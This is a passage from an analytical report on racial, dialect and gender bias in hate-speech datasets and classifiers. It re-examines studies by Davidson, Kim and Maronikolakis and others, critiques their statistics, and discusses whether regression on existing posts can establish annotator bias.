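In 2019 Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. Two have already appeared in this report, one released by Davidson and colleagues in 2017 (the Davidson dataset) and one by Founta and colleagues (the Founta dataset). The third was a set of 16,849 tweets that Waseem and Hovy sorted into racism, sexism and neither in 2016. The fourth was a set of 6,909 tweets that Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label the same year. The fifth was a set of 20,360 tweets that Golbeck and colleagues labelled as harassment or not in 2017.

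Each classifier was a logistic regression that used phrases of one to three words. Davidson and colleagues ran all five on the Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets they had selected with the dialect model. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each class across the samples.

| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
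|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson dataset | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson dataset | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta dataset | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta dataset | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

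Only the racism class of Waseem and Hovy was assigned more often to white-aligned tweets than to Black-aligned ones, and the classifier hardly ever used it. Most of its racist training examples attack Muslims, so it had little chance to learn to recognise anti-Black racism. Expert labelling did not remove the gap, since the classifier trained on the activists' labels labelled Black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

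Most of these flags were probably wrong. The Founta classifier classified 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or abusive, but Founta and colleagues estimated that no kind of abuse makes up more than about 3% of tweets. In a test on tweets held back from training, annotators had given the hateful label to only a third of those the classifier called hateful. The ratios of flag rates are therefore closer than usual to ratios of false positive rates, although nobody had checked these tweets for abuse.

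An alternative explanation is that the two groups use offensive words at different rates. Davidson and colleagues addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, in samples of 100. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", the gap in hate labels reversed. The Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, and the Founta classifier labelled 91.2% and 93.0%. Among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones "hateful", a wider ratio than in the full comparison.

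Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist. This fits the sexism classes: among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the activists' labels chose sexism for 34.9% of Black-aligned and 29.0% of white-aligned tweets. It fits the Davidson and Founta classifiers less well, because they flagged at least 99% of tweets with either word, in both groups, as one kind of abuse or the other. A platform that deleted both kinds would delete nearly all tweets containing either word, and so would treat the two groups alike.

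The two words still can't explain much of the overall gap. Together they occur in at most about 4% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.65% of white-aligned ones. Even if the Founta classifier flagged every such tweet, the two words would account for only a little over 3 percentage points of a gap of almost 15. The rest must come from other features, which could be other swear words or harmless features of AAE.

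The significance tests in this study deserve little weight. Davidson and colleagues ran a t-test on the 1,000 sample averages from each group as if each were a separate observation, but a researcher can draw any number of bootstrap samples (random samples taken with replacement from the same data). They report a t-value of 121 for the Davidson classifier's hate class. Comparing a single sample of 1,000 tweets from each group would give a value of about 4, and drawing 1,000 such samples multiplies it by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Drawing 4,000 would have doubled the reported t-value without adding any tweets. The large gaps would still be significant under a sounder test because the corpora are so big, but the small ones might not be. For example, the Davidson classifier's hate-class rates for tweets with "bitch" were 1.7% and 1.5%, a difference the study marks as significant at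 the 0.001 level.

The smallest rates in the keyword comparison may also be too high. Several are exactly 1%, or one tweet in a sample of 100, and some sets of mutually exclusive classes add up to more than 100%. For Black-aligned tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier's hateful, abusive and spam shares total 100.9%. Both problems would arise if samples with no tweets in a class were left out of that class's average. This would not affect the main results.

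### Adding gender in the Founta dataset

Kim and colleagues presented their 2020 study as the first systematic evidence of intersectional bias in hate-speech and abusive-language datasets. They examined the annotators' labels without training an abuse classifier, using the 91,951 tweets that remained in the Founta dataset after they removed 8,045 duplicates. They expected annotators to label tweets in African American English (AAE) abusive and hateful more often than white-aligned tweets, and to label AAE tweets that resembled men's writing hateful most often of all. They based the second expectation on research on how American media portray Black men as threatening and criminal.

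They first compared the shares of abusive, hateful and normal labels in the four groups, and resampled the data 1,000 times to obtain 95% confidence intervals. Computed in the usual way, such an interval does not narrow as the number of resamples grows, so it avoids the problem with the t-test above. AAE tweets received the abusive label far more often than white-aligned tweets, and gender made little difference. The hateful label followed another pattern. Annotators gave it to AAE men's tweets much more often than to those of any other group, and to AAE women's tweets only slightly more often than to white-aligned ones. ("Men's" and "women's" here, as in the rest of this section, mean posts that a gender model assigned to that group.)

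Kim and colleagues then fitted two logistic regressions for each label. The first used race, gender and their interaction. The second added political party, inferred from the tweet's wording, and its interaction with race. Both gave similar results. AAE tweets were up to 3.7 times as likely to carry the abusive label, and AAE men's tweets were up to 77% more likely to carry the hateful label. Only the result for AAE men is intersectional, because the other concerns dialect alone.

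It is unclear whether these figures refer to odds or probabilities. Kim and colleagues call them "likelihoods" calculated from the regression estimates, and they use the same word in the notes published with their replication files without explaining which they mean. The difference is small for the hateful label. Starting from a rate of 5%, a 77% increase gives 8.9% if it applies to the probability and 8.5% if it applies to the odds. The difference is much larger for the abusive label, where starting from 15% and multiplying by 3.7 gives 56% for the probability and 40% for the odds.

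The comparison group is uncertain too. The abstract describes AAE men's tweets as 77% more likely to be hateful "compared to the others". But in a regression that includes race and gender, the term for AAE men is normally the interaction between the two. An interaction of 1.77 would mean that the odds ratio between men and women is 1.77 times as large in AAE as in white-aligned English. AAE men's tweets could then be far more than 77% likelier to be hateful than the other groups'. Publishing the four rates as numbers would have settled both points.

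The control for party adds less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues included it because they thought annotators were likely to be politically biased if they were American, but fewer than a tenth of the Founta annotators worked from the United States. The party label is also a guess from the text, correct about 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues themselves call the intersectional effect small and ask readers not to take the findings at face value.

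### The interaction contrast in three datasets

Maronikolakis and colleagues extended the comparison to the Davidson dataset and HateXplain in 2022, using the dialect and gender models described in the previous section. They concluded that annotators disproportionately labelled AAE posts and masculine posts as hateful and offensive, especially posts that were both. They did not calculate an interaction contrast, but they published the rates needed for one. The table gives the share of each group's posts with a hateful label. The contrast is the gender gap in AAE posts minus the gap in SAE posts, and the last column gives the AAE gender ratio divided by the SAE one.

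| Dataset | AAE men | AAE women | SAE men | SAE women | Contrast (points) | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 27.9% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% | +16.0 | 1.38 |
| Davidson | 6.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 2.3% | +0.3 | 0.84 |
| HateXplain | 19.4% | 5.6% | 34.4% | 16.0% | −4.6 | 1.61 |

In the Founta dataset, being a man is associated with a larger increase in hateful labels for AAE posts than for SAE posts, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Given the published group sizes, the margin of error for the contrast is about ±3.5 points, and the ratio of ratios could plausibly lie between 1.05 and 1.8. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the interaction is much clearer in points than in ratios. On the odds scale the interaction is 1.69, close to the 1.77 reported by Kim and colleagues. This fits the reading of their figure as an interaction term, though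 different gender models could also have produced similar numbers by coincidence. Because the two studies used the same tweets and labels, their agreement shows only that the pattern holds when the gender model changes.

The other two datasets do not reproduce this result. In both, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale, and the contrast in the Davidson dataset is much smaller than its margin of error of about ±2 points. Overall, annotators in both datasets also labelled AAE posts hateful less often than SAE posts (4.0% against 7.5% in the Davidson dataset, and 15.3% against 35.0% in HateXplain, where most of the hateful posts come from Gab).

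In the Davidson figures, AAE posts have a lower hateful rate than SAE posts overall, yet AAE men and AAE women both have higher rates than their SAE counterparts. This can happen because the gender model left many posts unlabelled. Both SAE gender groups fall well below the SAE average of 7.5%, so the SAE posts without a gender label must be hateful much more often than that. The AAE posts without a gender label must be hateful less often than the AAE average. Restricting the analysis to posts with a confident gender label therefore reverses the comparison between dialects, and it may also change the interaction between dialect and gender.

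The HateXplain contrast rests on too few posts to interpret. The version of the paper in the workshop proceedings lists 240 posts by AAE women, of which 44.4% were neutral, 50.0% offensive and 5.6% hateful. Those percentages are impossible for 240 posts, because 13 hateful posts would be 5.4% and 14 would be 5.8%. The smallest group they fit is 18 posts (8 neutral, 9 offensive and 1 hateful), though they also fit some larger groups. The percentages for AAE men are also impossible for the stated 250 posts. The paper gives 1,103 as the total for women's posts but lists 2,376 by SAE women alone. It also gives 1,103 as the total for AAE posts, so the figure may be a copying error.

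If the group did contain 18 posts, one more hateful label would raise the rate for AAE women from 5.6% to 11.1%. The contrast would move from −4.6 to −10.1 points, and the ratio of ratios would fall from 1.61 to 0.81, changing direction. Only the original data could show how many posts the group contained.

### Hateful labels alone and all abusive labels together

A platform might act on offensive or abusive posts as well as hateful ones. The combined share of these posts, which is everything annotators labelled as other than neutral, shows a different set of interactions from the hateful label alone.

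| Dataset | AAE men | AAE women | SAE men | SAE women | Contrast (points) | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 81.7% | 78.2% | 13.1% | 13.8% | +4.2 | 1.10 |
| Davidson | 95.3% | 93.2% | 23.0% | 50.0% | +29.1 | 2.22 |
| HateXplain | 40.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 41.1% | −32.3 | 0.51 |

When the hateful and abusive labels are combined, the gender contrast in the Founta data shrinks from 16 points to about 4, barely above its margin of error. Annotators gave one of these two labels to about four in five AAE posts, whichever gender the model assigned to the writer. They labelled the men's posts hateful more often (27.9% against 8.8%) and the women's posts abusive more often (69.4% against 53.8%). The best-known intersectional result in this literature is thus mostly a difference in which negative label AAE posts received. That difference would matter a great deal on a platform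 that suspends accounts for hate speech but only hides abusive posts. If a platform deleted both, AAE writers would still be affected very heavily by dialect but little by gender.

The 15.6-point gap in abusive labels also seems inconsistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that gender hardly affected that label. Maronikolakis and colleagues dropped posts with low-confidence gender predictions, which may explain the difference.

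The Davidson dataset shows the opposite change, from almost no interaction in hateful labels to a very large one in all negative labels combined. The interaction comes from the SAE posts. Annotators labelled half of the SAE women's posts hateful or offensive, against 23% of the men's, a gap that a study counting only hate speech would have missed. They labelled more than nine in ten AAE posts that way, which left no room for a gender gap of similar size. One plausible reason for the SAE gap is that annotators tended to treat sexist terms as offensive rather than hateful, and the gender model may be more likely to classify posts with such terms as women's.

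HateXplain has a negative contrast on both scales because the gender gap reverses direction between dialects. Such a reversal would be the clearest kind of interaction, but the group of AAE women is too small for a reliable estimate.

In *Intersectional Identities and Machine Learning*, Fitzsimons (2022) predicted the race and gender of people whose tweets crowdworkers had tagged as abusive, hateful or spam, and asked whether some groups appeared more often among the tagged tweets. Fitzsimons reports that some racial and intersectional groups did, and that language consistent with white identity was the most likely to count as normal. The tags match those of the Founta dataset, so this is probably another analysis of the same labels and not an independent replication.

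A group's share of the posts labelled hateful depends on how much the group writes, as well as how often its posts receive the label. In the published Founta counts, SAE men wrote about 53% of the posts labelled hateful across the four groups and AAE men about 19%, although a post by an AAE man was five times as likely to be labelled hateful as one by an SAE man. A group's share of hateful posts can therefore be used to judge unequal treatment only if it is compared with the group's share of all posts.

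### What BERT learned from balanced data

Maronikolakis and colleagues also tested whether a classifier learns these patterns, and whether balancing its training data removes them. They used only the Davidson dataset because the other two contain too little AAE. They trained BERT once on a random sample and once on a sample of the same size with equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets and equal numbers of masculine and feminine tweets. Both samples kept the original mix of labels. The table shows the share of posts that each version of BERT classified as hateful or offensive.

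| Posts | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| All women | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| All AAE | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| All SAE | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| AAE men | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| AAE women | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| SAE men | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| SAE women | 54.4% | 47.7% |

Balancing reduced the overall gender gap from 6.1 points to 0.1, but the dialect gap rose slightly, from 48.2 points to 50.0. Maronikolakis and colleagues suggest that the dialect gap comes from biased annotation, and the design of the experiment makes this plausible. Equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets do not help much if annotators labelled nearly all of the AAE tweets offensive, because BERT still learns to associate AAE with the offensive label.

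The gender result is less encouraging than the overall gap suggests. The gap closed mainly because BERT flagged more of the men's posts, and the women's flag rate also rose slightly. The near-zero average also hides a gap of 18.7 points between men and women who write in SAE, so an audit that tested gender alone would have passed this classifier. Balancing reduced the interaction contrast by about a third, from 28.3 points to 19.1. For the hateful class alone, the contrast was −2.5 points before and after balancing. Maronikolakis and colleagues do not say clearly whether they scored both versions on the same posts. If they did not, a change in the posts could account for some of the improvement.

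They also used LIME, a method that removes words from a post and records how the prediction changes, to find the words that contributed most to hateful predictions. For AAE posts in the Davidson and Founta datasets, these included forms of the n-word ending in "-a" or "-az". Davidson and colleagues had suspected the same source of error three years earlier in much simpler classifiers.

### Removing bias from one trait or from combinations

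If unequal numbers are not the main problem, an engineer can try to stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training. One part of their system, the encoder, turns a post into a list of numbers. A second part predicts from those numbers whether the post is abusive, and a third, the adversary, predicts whether it is AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the rest of the system to minimise

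0.05 × (error in predicting abuse) + 0.95 × (error of the adversary's output when the target is 0.5).

The encoder is trained to make the adversary always output 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, so it learns to discard information that reveals the dialect. It must also keep enough information to detect abuse, and because some words signal both dialect and abuse, it cannot do either perfectly.

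Xia and colleagues measured false positives on AAE posts in the test data and on another 20,000 AAE tweets that they assumed were harmless.

| Training data | AAE posts tested | Abusive or offensive, before | After | Hateful, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta test posts | 20.9% | 17.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Founta | 20,000 tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson test posts | 38.3% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
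| Davidson | 20,000 tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The method helped modestly with the Founta data, while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point, but worsened results with the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE posts in the Davidson test set toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two posts. The small test set does not explain why the rates also rose on the 20,000 tweets. A more likely reason is that dialect and label coincide so closely in this dataset that the encoder can't separate them.

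Xia and colleagues did not report results by gender, so their data don't show how the gains were split between men and women. If men and women wrote equal numbers of the harmless AAE posts in the Founta test set, the 3.2-point drop could be the average of a 6.4-point drop for men and no drop for women.

Correcting for each trait separately and then combining the corrections can make intersectional bias worse. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) tested this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words used in similar ways lie close together. A common correction finds the direction that separates, for example, male from female words, and removes it from every word. When the researchers added or averaged the directions for separate traits and removed the result, intersectional bias for gender and race was worse than with no correction.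 Combining the directions nonlinearly worked best. The test measured associations between words, so we can't infer from it how many posts a classifier would wrongly flag.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, compared separate and combined corrections on hate speech. They used the English tweets of Huang and colleagues, whose author labels come from profiles, not from the text. About 33,000 tweets had all four labels they needed: gender, race (white or other), age (above or below the median) and location (in or outside the United States). For each group, they measured how far the true positive rate, the share of the group's hateful posts that the classifier catches, differed from the overall rate.

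Four traits with two values each give 8 groups if each trait is considered separately and 16 if every group combines all four, such as older white American women. Including groups defined by only some of the traits, such as white women of any age or location, brings the total to 80. Subramanian and colleagues evaluated every method on all 80 groups but varied which groups the method was meant to equalise. Their more successful method trains the classifier to detect abuse as well as it can while keeping each group's true positive rate within a set distance of the overall rate. The table shows the fairest versions that lost no more than about 5% or 10% of predictive performance in preliminary tests.

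| Groups equalised | Average gap (5% limit) | Largest gap (5% limit) | Average gap (10% limit) | Largest gap (10% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 points | 33.8 | 10.2 points | 33.8 |
| Single traits (8) | 4.8 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 27.4 |
| Full combinations (16) | 6.3 | 25.4 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| All groups (80) | 5.9 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

Equalising single traits gave the smallest average gap in both cases, although Subramanian and colleagues write that the version with all 80 groups had the lowest average and maximum gaps. Single-trait correction still left at least one group far behind. When the researchers allowed a larger loss of performance, its average gap fell from 4.8 to 3.1 points, but its largest gap grew from 23.0 to 27.4. Someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the version with the larger gap for the worst-placed group.

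Including the combinations did not always help. Subramanian and colleagues also tried repeatedly removing identity information from a trained classifier's internal representation. Under the 5% limit, the version that targeted all 80 groups had a largest gap of 45.3 points, worse than with no correction. Some of these extremes will be due to chance, because the largest of 80 noisy gaps tends to overstate the true largest gap. If the 5,000 test tweets were spread evenly over the 16 full combinations, each would have about 310 tweets, perhaps 115 of them hateful.

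A large gap for one group does not by itself establish an interaction. Subramanian and colleagues do not give separate rates for the four combinations of race and gender, so their results cannot be used to test for one. They also measured only the share of hate speech that the classifier caught. A classifier corrected to equalise this share across groups could still flag harmless posts by women of colour at the highest rate.

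## Why regression on existing posts cannot establish the cause

In the Founta dataset, annotators labeled posts assigned to AAE men as hateful far more often than posts assigned to any other group. The annotators may have been biased against those posts. But the groups may also use different words, the search used to collect the data may have picked up unusual posts from some groups, or some groups may write more hate speech. Researchers often use regression to try to separate such explanations by comparing posts that are alike in other recorded features. Regression can't separate them here because which features to include depends on which explanation is true, and researchers can't tell that from the labels.

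### Four explanations for the same gap

Annotators create a gap when they misread friendly AAE posts as hostile. This is what most people mean by biased data.

The groups may instead differ in vocabulary or topic. If one group posts more about boxing, and annotators are harsh on violent wording, more of that group's posts will be labelled hateful even if the annotators apply the same rule to everyone.

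Keyword sampling can create a gap before annotators see any posts, because the posts it collects may be less typical of some groups than of others.

Some groups may also write more hate speech than others, so equal flag rates wouldn't necessarily mean that annotators are unbiased. Davidson and colleagues expected racist language to be more common in white-aligned tweets, because white people often direct racism at African Americans. If they are right, annotators who flagged both groups equally often for racism would be treating one of them unfairly.

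To tell annotators' misreading from a real difference in abuse, a researcher must know which posts are hateful. Studies of policing face a similar problem. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a case about street stops, the city's experts compared the racial mix of the people stopped with the mix in crime victims' descriptions of suspects. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, notes that the true rates at which racial groups commit offences are difficult to know. The city's benchmark at least came from people other than the officers, whereas in a hate-speech dataset the only record of which posts are hateful usually comes from the annotators suspected of misreading them.

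If AAE speakers who could see the surrounding conversation relabeled the posts and often disagreed with the original annotators, that would be evidence that the original annotators had misread the posts. Reanalyzing the old labels cannot provide this evidence because it requires new labels.

### An interaction from a single word

Suppose annotators ignore the author's identity and label as hateful 40% of the posts that contain a certain word and 2% of all other posts. The four groups each write 1,000 posts but use the word at different rates. The numbers are invented.

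| Group | Posts with the word | Of these, labelled hateful | Other posts labelled hateful | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE men | 200 | 80 | 16 | 9.6% |
| AAE women | 50 | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| SAE men | 30 | 12 | 19.4 | 3.1% |
| SAE women | 10 | 4 | 19.8 | 2.4% |

The gender gap is 5.7 points in AAE and about 0.8 in SAE, so the interaction contrast is about 4.9 points. This contrast comes entirely from word use. The word raises the chance of a hateful label by 38 points, and the gender gap in using it is 13 points larger in AAE than in SAE (15 points versus 2). Multiplying 38 points by 0.13 gives 4.9. On the odds scale, the interaction is 1.97, larger than the 1.77 that Kim and colleagues seem to report. An interaction as large as theirs can therefore arise without any reaction to race or gender.

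A logistic regression for these posts might take the form

log odds of a hateful label = a + b × AAE + c × man + d × (AAE × man) + e × word,

where each named variable is 1 if it applies to the post and 0 if it doesn't. Without the last term, d is the logarithm of 1.97. With it, b, c and d all fall to zero, and e corresponds to an odds ratio of about 33. A researcher might then conclude that annotators react to the word and treat all four groups alike.

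That conclusion could be badly wrong. Suppose that the word is a reclaimed slur, that every AAE post containing it is friendly, and that all the other labels are correct. Then annotators wrongly flagged 80 of the 984 harmless posts by AAE men and 20 of the 981 by AAE women. The false positive rates are 8.1% and 2.0%, and the rates for both SAE groups are zero, so the interaction contrast is 6.1 points. If the annotators were instead right about every post, all four false positive rates would be zero. The recorded labels are identical in both cases, so any regression on them would produce the same estimates.

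### Confounders and mediators

A confounder, such as the platform a HateXplain post came from, affects both the group a post falls into and the label it gets. A mediator is affected by the group and in turn affects the label. For example, writing in AAE makes some words more likely, and those words make a hateful label more likely. To estimate the total effect of a trait, a regression should include the confounders and leave out the mediators, because including a mediator removes the part of the effect that runs through it.

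Whether the word in the example is a confounder or a mediator depends on the question. To test whether annotators penalise AAE grammar, a researcher should adjust for the word, because it tends to accompany that grammar and affects the label separately. That adjustment would be wrong in a study of what happens to people who write in AAE, because the word is one of the reasons they are flagged.

The word may also be part of AAE, which would make it part of the treatment, the thing whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, call adjusting for part of the treatment a "bad control". A researcher who defined AAE as grammar alone and one who included its vocabulary could run different regressions on the same posts and both be right, because they would be asking different questions.

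Adjusting for a word can also make the comparison less fair. If AAE writers mostly use a slur among friends while SAE writers mostly use it as an insult, looking only at posts that contain it compares friendly AAE posts with hostile SAE ones. Equal flag rates would then be a sign of bias. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets with the n-word ending in "-a" to be labelled more negatively. The slightly higher hate rates they found for those tweets in their keyword-matched test therefore do not show that the annotators or the classifiers were unbiased.

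Adding more features to the regression would not solve the problem. When annotators see only the text, an author's race and gender can affect the label only through the text. A regression that included every relevant feature of the text would therefore find no effect of identity, however prejudiced the annotators were, so this result would not show whether the labels were fair. With text-only labels, it is more useful to ask which features raise the chance of a hateful label and whether they should.

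### How the search changes the interaction

So far, the example has used a random sample of each group's posts. Suppose researchers instead keep every post that contains the word and a random tenth of the rest. The annotators behave as before.

| | All posts | Keyword-heavy sample |
|---|---|---|
| AAE men | 9.6% | 29.1% |
| AAE women | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| SAE men | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| SAE women | 2.4% | 5.5% |
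| Interaction contrast | 4.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Ratio of ratios | 1.87 | 0.96 |

The interaction grows on the additive scale and nearly disappears on the multiplicative one. If the researchers kept only posts with the word, all four groups would have a flag rate of 40%, and neither scale would show an interaction. Datasets built with different searches can therefore give different results on intersectional bias even when their annotators behave identically. This might explain some of the difference between results from the Founta and Davidson datasets.

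Researchers can correct for this kind of selection if they know how the search worked. In this example, they would count each post without the word ten times to restore the original rates. But weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of being included. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a term from the Hatebase lexicon, so weighting can't recover how annotators would have labelled tweets without such terms.

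Selection is harder to correct when it depends on a judgement that may be biased. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* disputes the use of ordinary regression to look for racial bias in police violence, because selection has already distorted the available records. Such records might cover only the people whom officers chose to stop. If officers stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, a larger share of the Black people in the records will have given no reason for force, so equal rates of force after a stop could hide bias.

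The boosted portion of the Founta dataset could have a similar problem, because its tweets were selected partly for negative sentiment. If friendly AAE tweets were wrongly scored as negative, the boosted portion would contain extra friendly AAE tweets. Annotators could then judge AAE tweets more harshly than similar SAE tweets and still flag AAE tweets no more often overall.

### Separate questions about dialect, perceived identity and their combination

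For one annotator and one post, the causal effect of a change is the difference between the label the annotator gives with the change and the label they would have given without it. Researchers can observe only one of these labels, so they compare averages over many posts and annotators. If they assign the conditions at random, the posts in each condition are alike on average. Nobody randomly assigned the conditions in an existing dataset, so researchers who use regression have to assume that their controls make the groups comparable.

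"Are annotators biased against Black men?" could mean several things:

- **The effect of dialect.** Would annotators label a message differently if the author had written it in SAE instead of AAE?
- **The effect of perceived race and gender.** Would they label the same text differently if they believed that a white woman, and not a Black man, had written it?
- **The effect of the combination.** Does changing the perceived gender make a larger difference when annotators believe the author is Black than when they believe the author is white?

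The last of these is the interaction contrast from the first section in causal form. Let P(Black man) be the share of a set of posts that annotators would label hateful if they believed a Black man had written all of them, and define the other three shares in the same way. The causal contrast is

[P(Black man) − P(Black woman)] − [P(white man) − P(white woman)].

The posts are the same in all four terms, so differences in vocabulary can't produce the result. The Founta figures have the same form, but each of their four rates comes from a different set of posts. A researcher could also replace perceived race with dialect and test whether changing the perceived gender matters more for the AAE version of a message than for the SAE version.

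An annotator may flag a phrase in African American English (AAE) because they don't understand it, without thinking about the author's race. Another may understand the phrase, infer that the author is Black and react to that. Teaching annotators about AAE might help with the first problem but not the second.

An experiment that varies only dialect also cannot establish that gender changes the effect of dialect. Suppose researchers rewrite real AAE posts into SAE and find that this lowers the flag rate more for men's posts than for women's. This would show that the effect of dialect differs between the two sets of posts, but the difference may arise because the men and women wrote about different things. To attribute it to gender, the researchers would also have to vary the gender that annotators perceive.

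### Whether race can be a cause

Some statisticians object to any question about the effect of a person's race. They hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", a phrase that goes back to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. This means that a cause must be something that could in principle be given to a person or withheld, like a drug. Holland argued that race is an attribute, and that a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, add that everything about a person comes after race has begun to shape their life, and that the meaning of race is unstable. Since education, neighbourhood and ways of speaking all come later, adjusting for any of them may remove part of the effect under study.

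Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by studying perceived race instead of race itself. The decision-maker, such as an employer or an annotator, is the subject of the experiment, and the treatment is the race they perceive. The treatment begins at the moment of perception, so a researcher can adjust for facts that were settled before then.

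The timing determines which controls are legitimate. Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly. The judge rejected the evidence because the expert had not controlled for factors such as the drivers' manner towards the police. But an officer sees a driver's manner only after making the stop, and may interpret or record it differently because of the driver's ethnicity. A hate-speech researcher who adjusted for how hostile the annotators found each post would run the same risk.

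Choosing a starting point also involves a moral judgement. In his 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner says that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. American law does not usually hold an employer responsible for its applicants' unequal schooling. It may be less lenient toward a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest. A platform that defends its flag rates by pointing out that AAE speakers use different words is asking to be excused as the employer is, and it's hard to see why it should be if those words are harmless.

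Even with this approach, a regression can't establish the cause if the annotators saw only the text of each post. They must guess the author's race from the wording, and identical wording gives them identical evidence. The data therefore contain almost no cases in which the perceived race changes while the text stays the same. Different annotators may guess differently, but the datasets don't record their guesses.

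Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose breaking race into elements such as dialect, name, skin tone and neighbourhood, some of which can change even though race as a whole can't. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue or study variation in one element within a racial group. Names are useful cues because some are strongly associated with a group. Wasow and Sen's slides list about 90% of Americans named Washington as Black and 98% of those named Yoder as white. A researcher controls which name an annotator sees but not what the annotator concludes from it, so strictly speaking the experiment measures the effect of the signal. This approach suits hate-speech research because dialect is one of the elements. The effects of dialect and of a stated name are separate findings, and neither measures the effect of race as a whole.

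Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that race has an isolated effect. She argues that race is a system of social meanings, so changing the signal of a person's race also changes what everything else about them means. For example, employers may value the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant because of the history of segregated schools. Two applicants with matching credentials therefore differ in more than race. She still considers experiments that compare such applicants valuable. In her view, they provide evidence of discrimination because we already believe that the applicants deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate race.

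Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to perception. Someone who perceives a person as Black may, in the same act, form beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. If annotators find a post more threatening because they think a Black man wrote it, adjusting for perceived threat would remove the bias that Kim and colleagues were looking for. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state what they think race is and what fair treatment would be, but do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible.

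The reclaimed slur is the clearest case of this problem in abuse detection. The same word can be friendly from a Black author and insulting from a white one, so a moderator who treats the two posts identically may be making a mistake. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user applies the n-word ending in "-a" to a Black user, without claiming to have an answer. An experiment can measure how much the author's stated identity changes the label, but deciding whether that change is bias requires a judgment about what the word means when each author uses it. The critique has much less force for an ordinary post about the weather, because the post's meaning hardly depends on the author.

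Bright, Malinsky and Thompson, in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (2016), defend causal language about identity, arguing that some characteristic claims of intersectionality theory can be stated as causal claims and tested. They use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the one-word example, arrows would run from dialect and gender to the word, and from the word to the label. If annotators also reacted to who they thought the author was, the graph would need a path through that perception. To draw the graph, a researcher has to specify which path they mean, although the arrows alone don't show how large an interaction is.

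*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement about whether race is a cause, because studies of race often violate the conditions needed to infer causation. For hate-speech datasets, that caution seems right about race as a whole. It needn't extend to dialect or to what annotators are told about a post's author, because researchers can vary both and observe how annotators respond.

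### What an observational audit can still establish

Kim and colleagues call their evidence associational and ask for an experiment. Comparing existing posts is still worthwhile, because a disparity in who gets silenced can matter whatever its cause. In the one-word example, a platform that removed every flagged post would delete about 96,000 of every million posts by AAE men and 24,000 of every million by SAE women. If most of the deleted posts were friendly, the people who wrote them would lose them whether the cause was a clumsy word rule or a prejudiced moderator. The platform would have good reason to change the rule before finding out why its annotators chose their labels.

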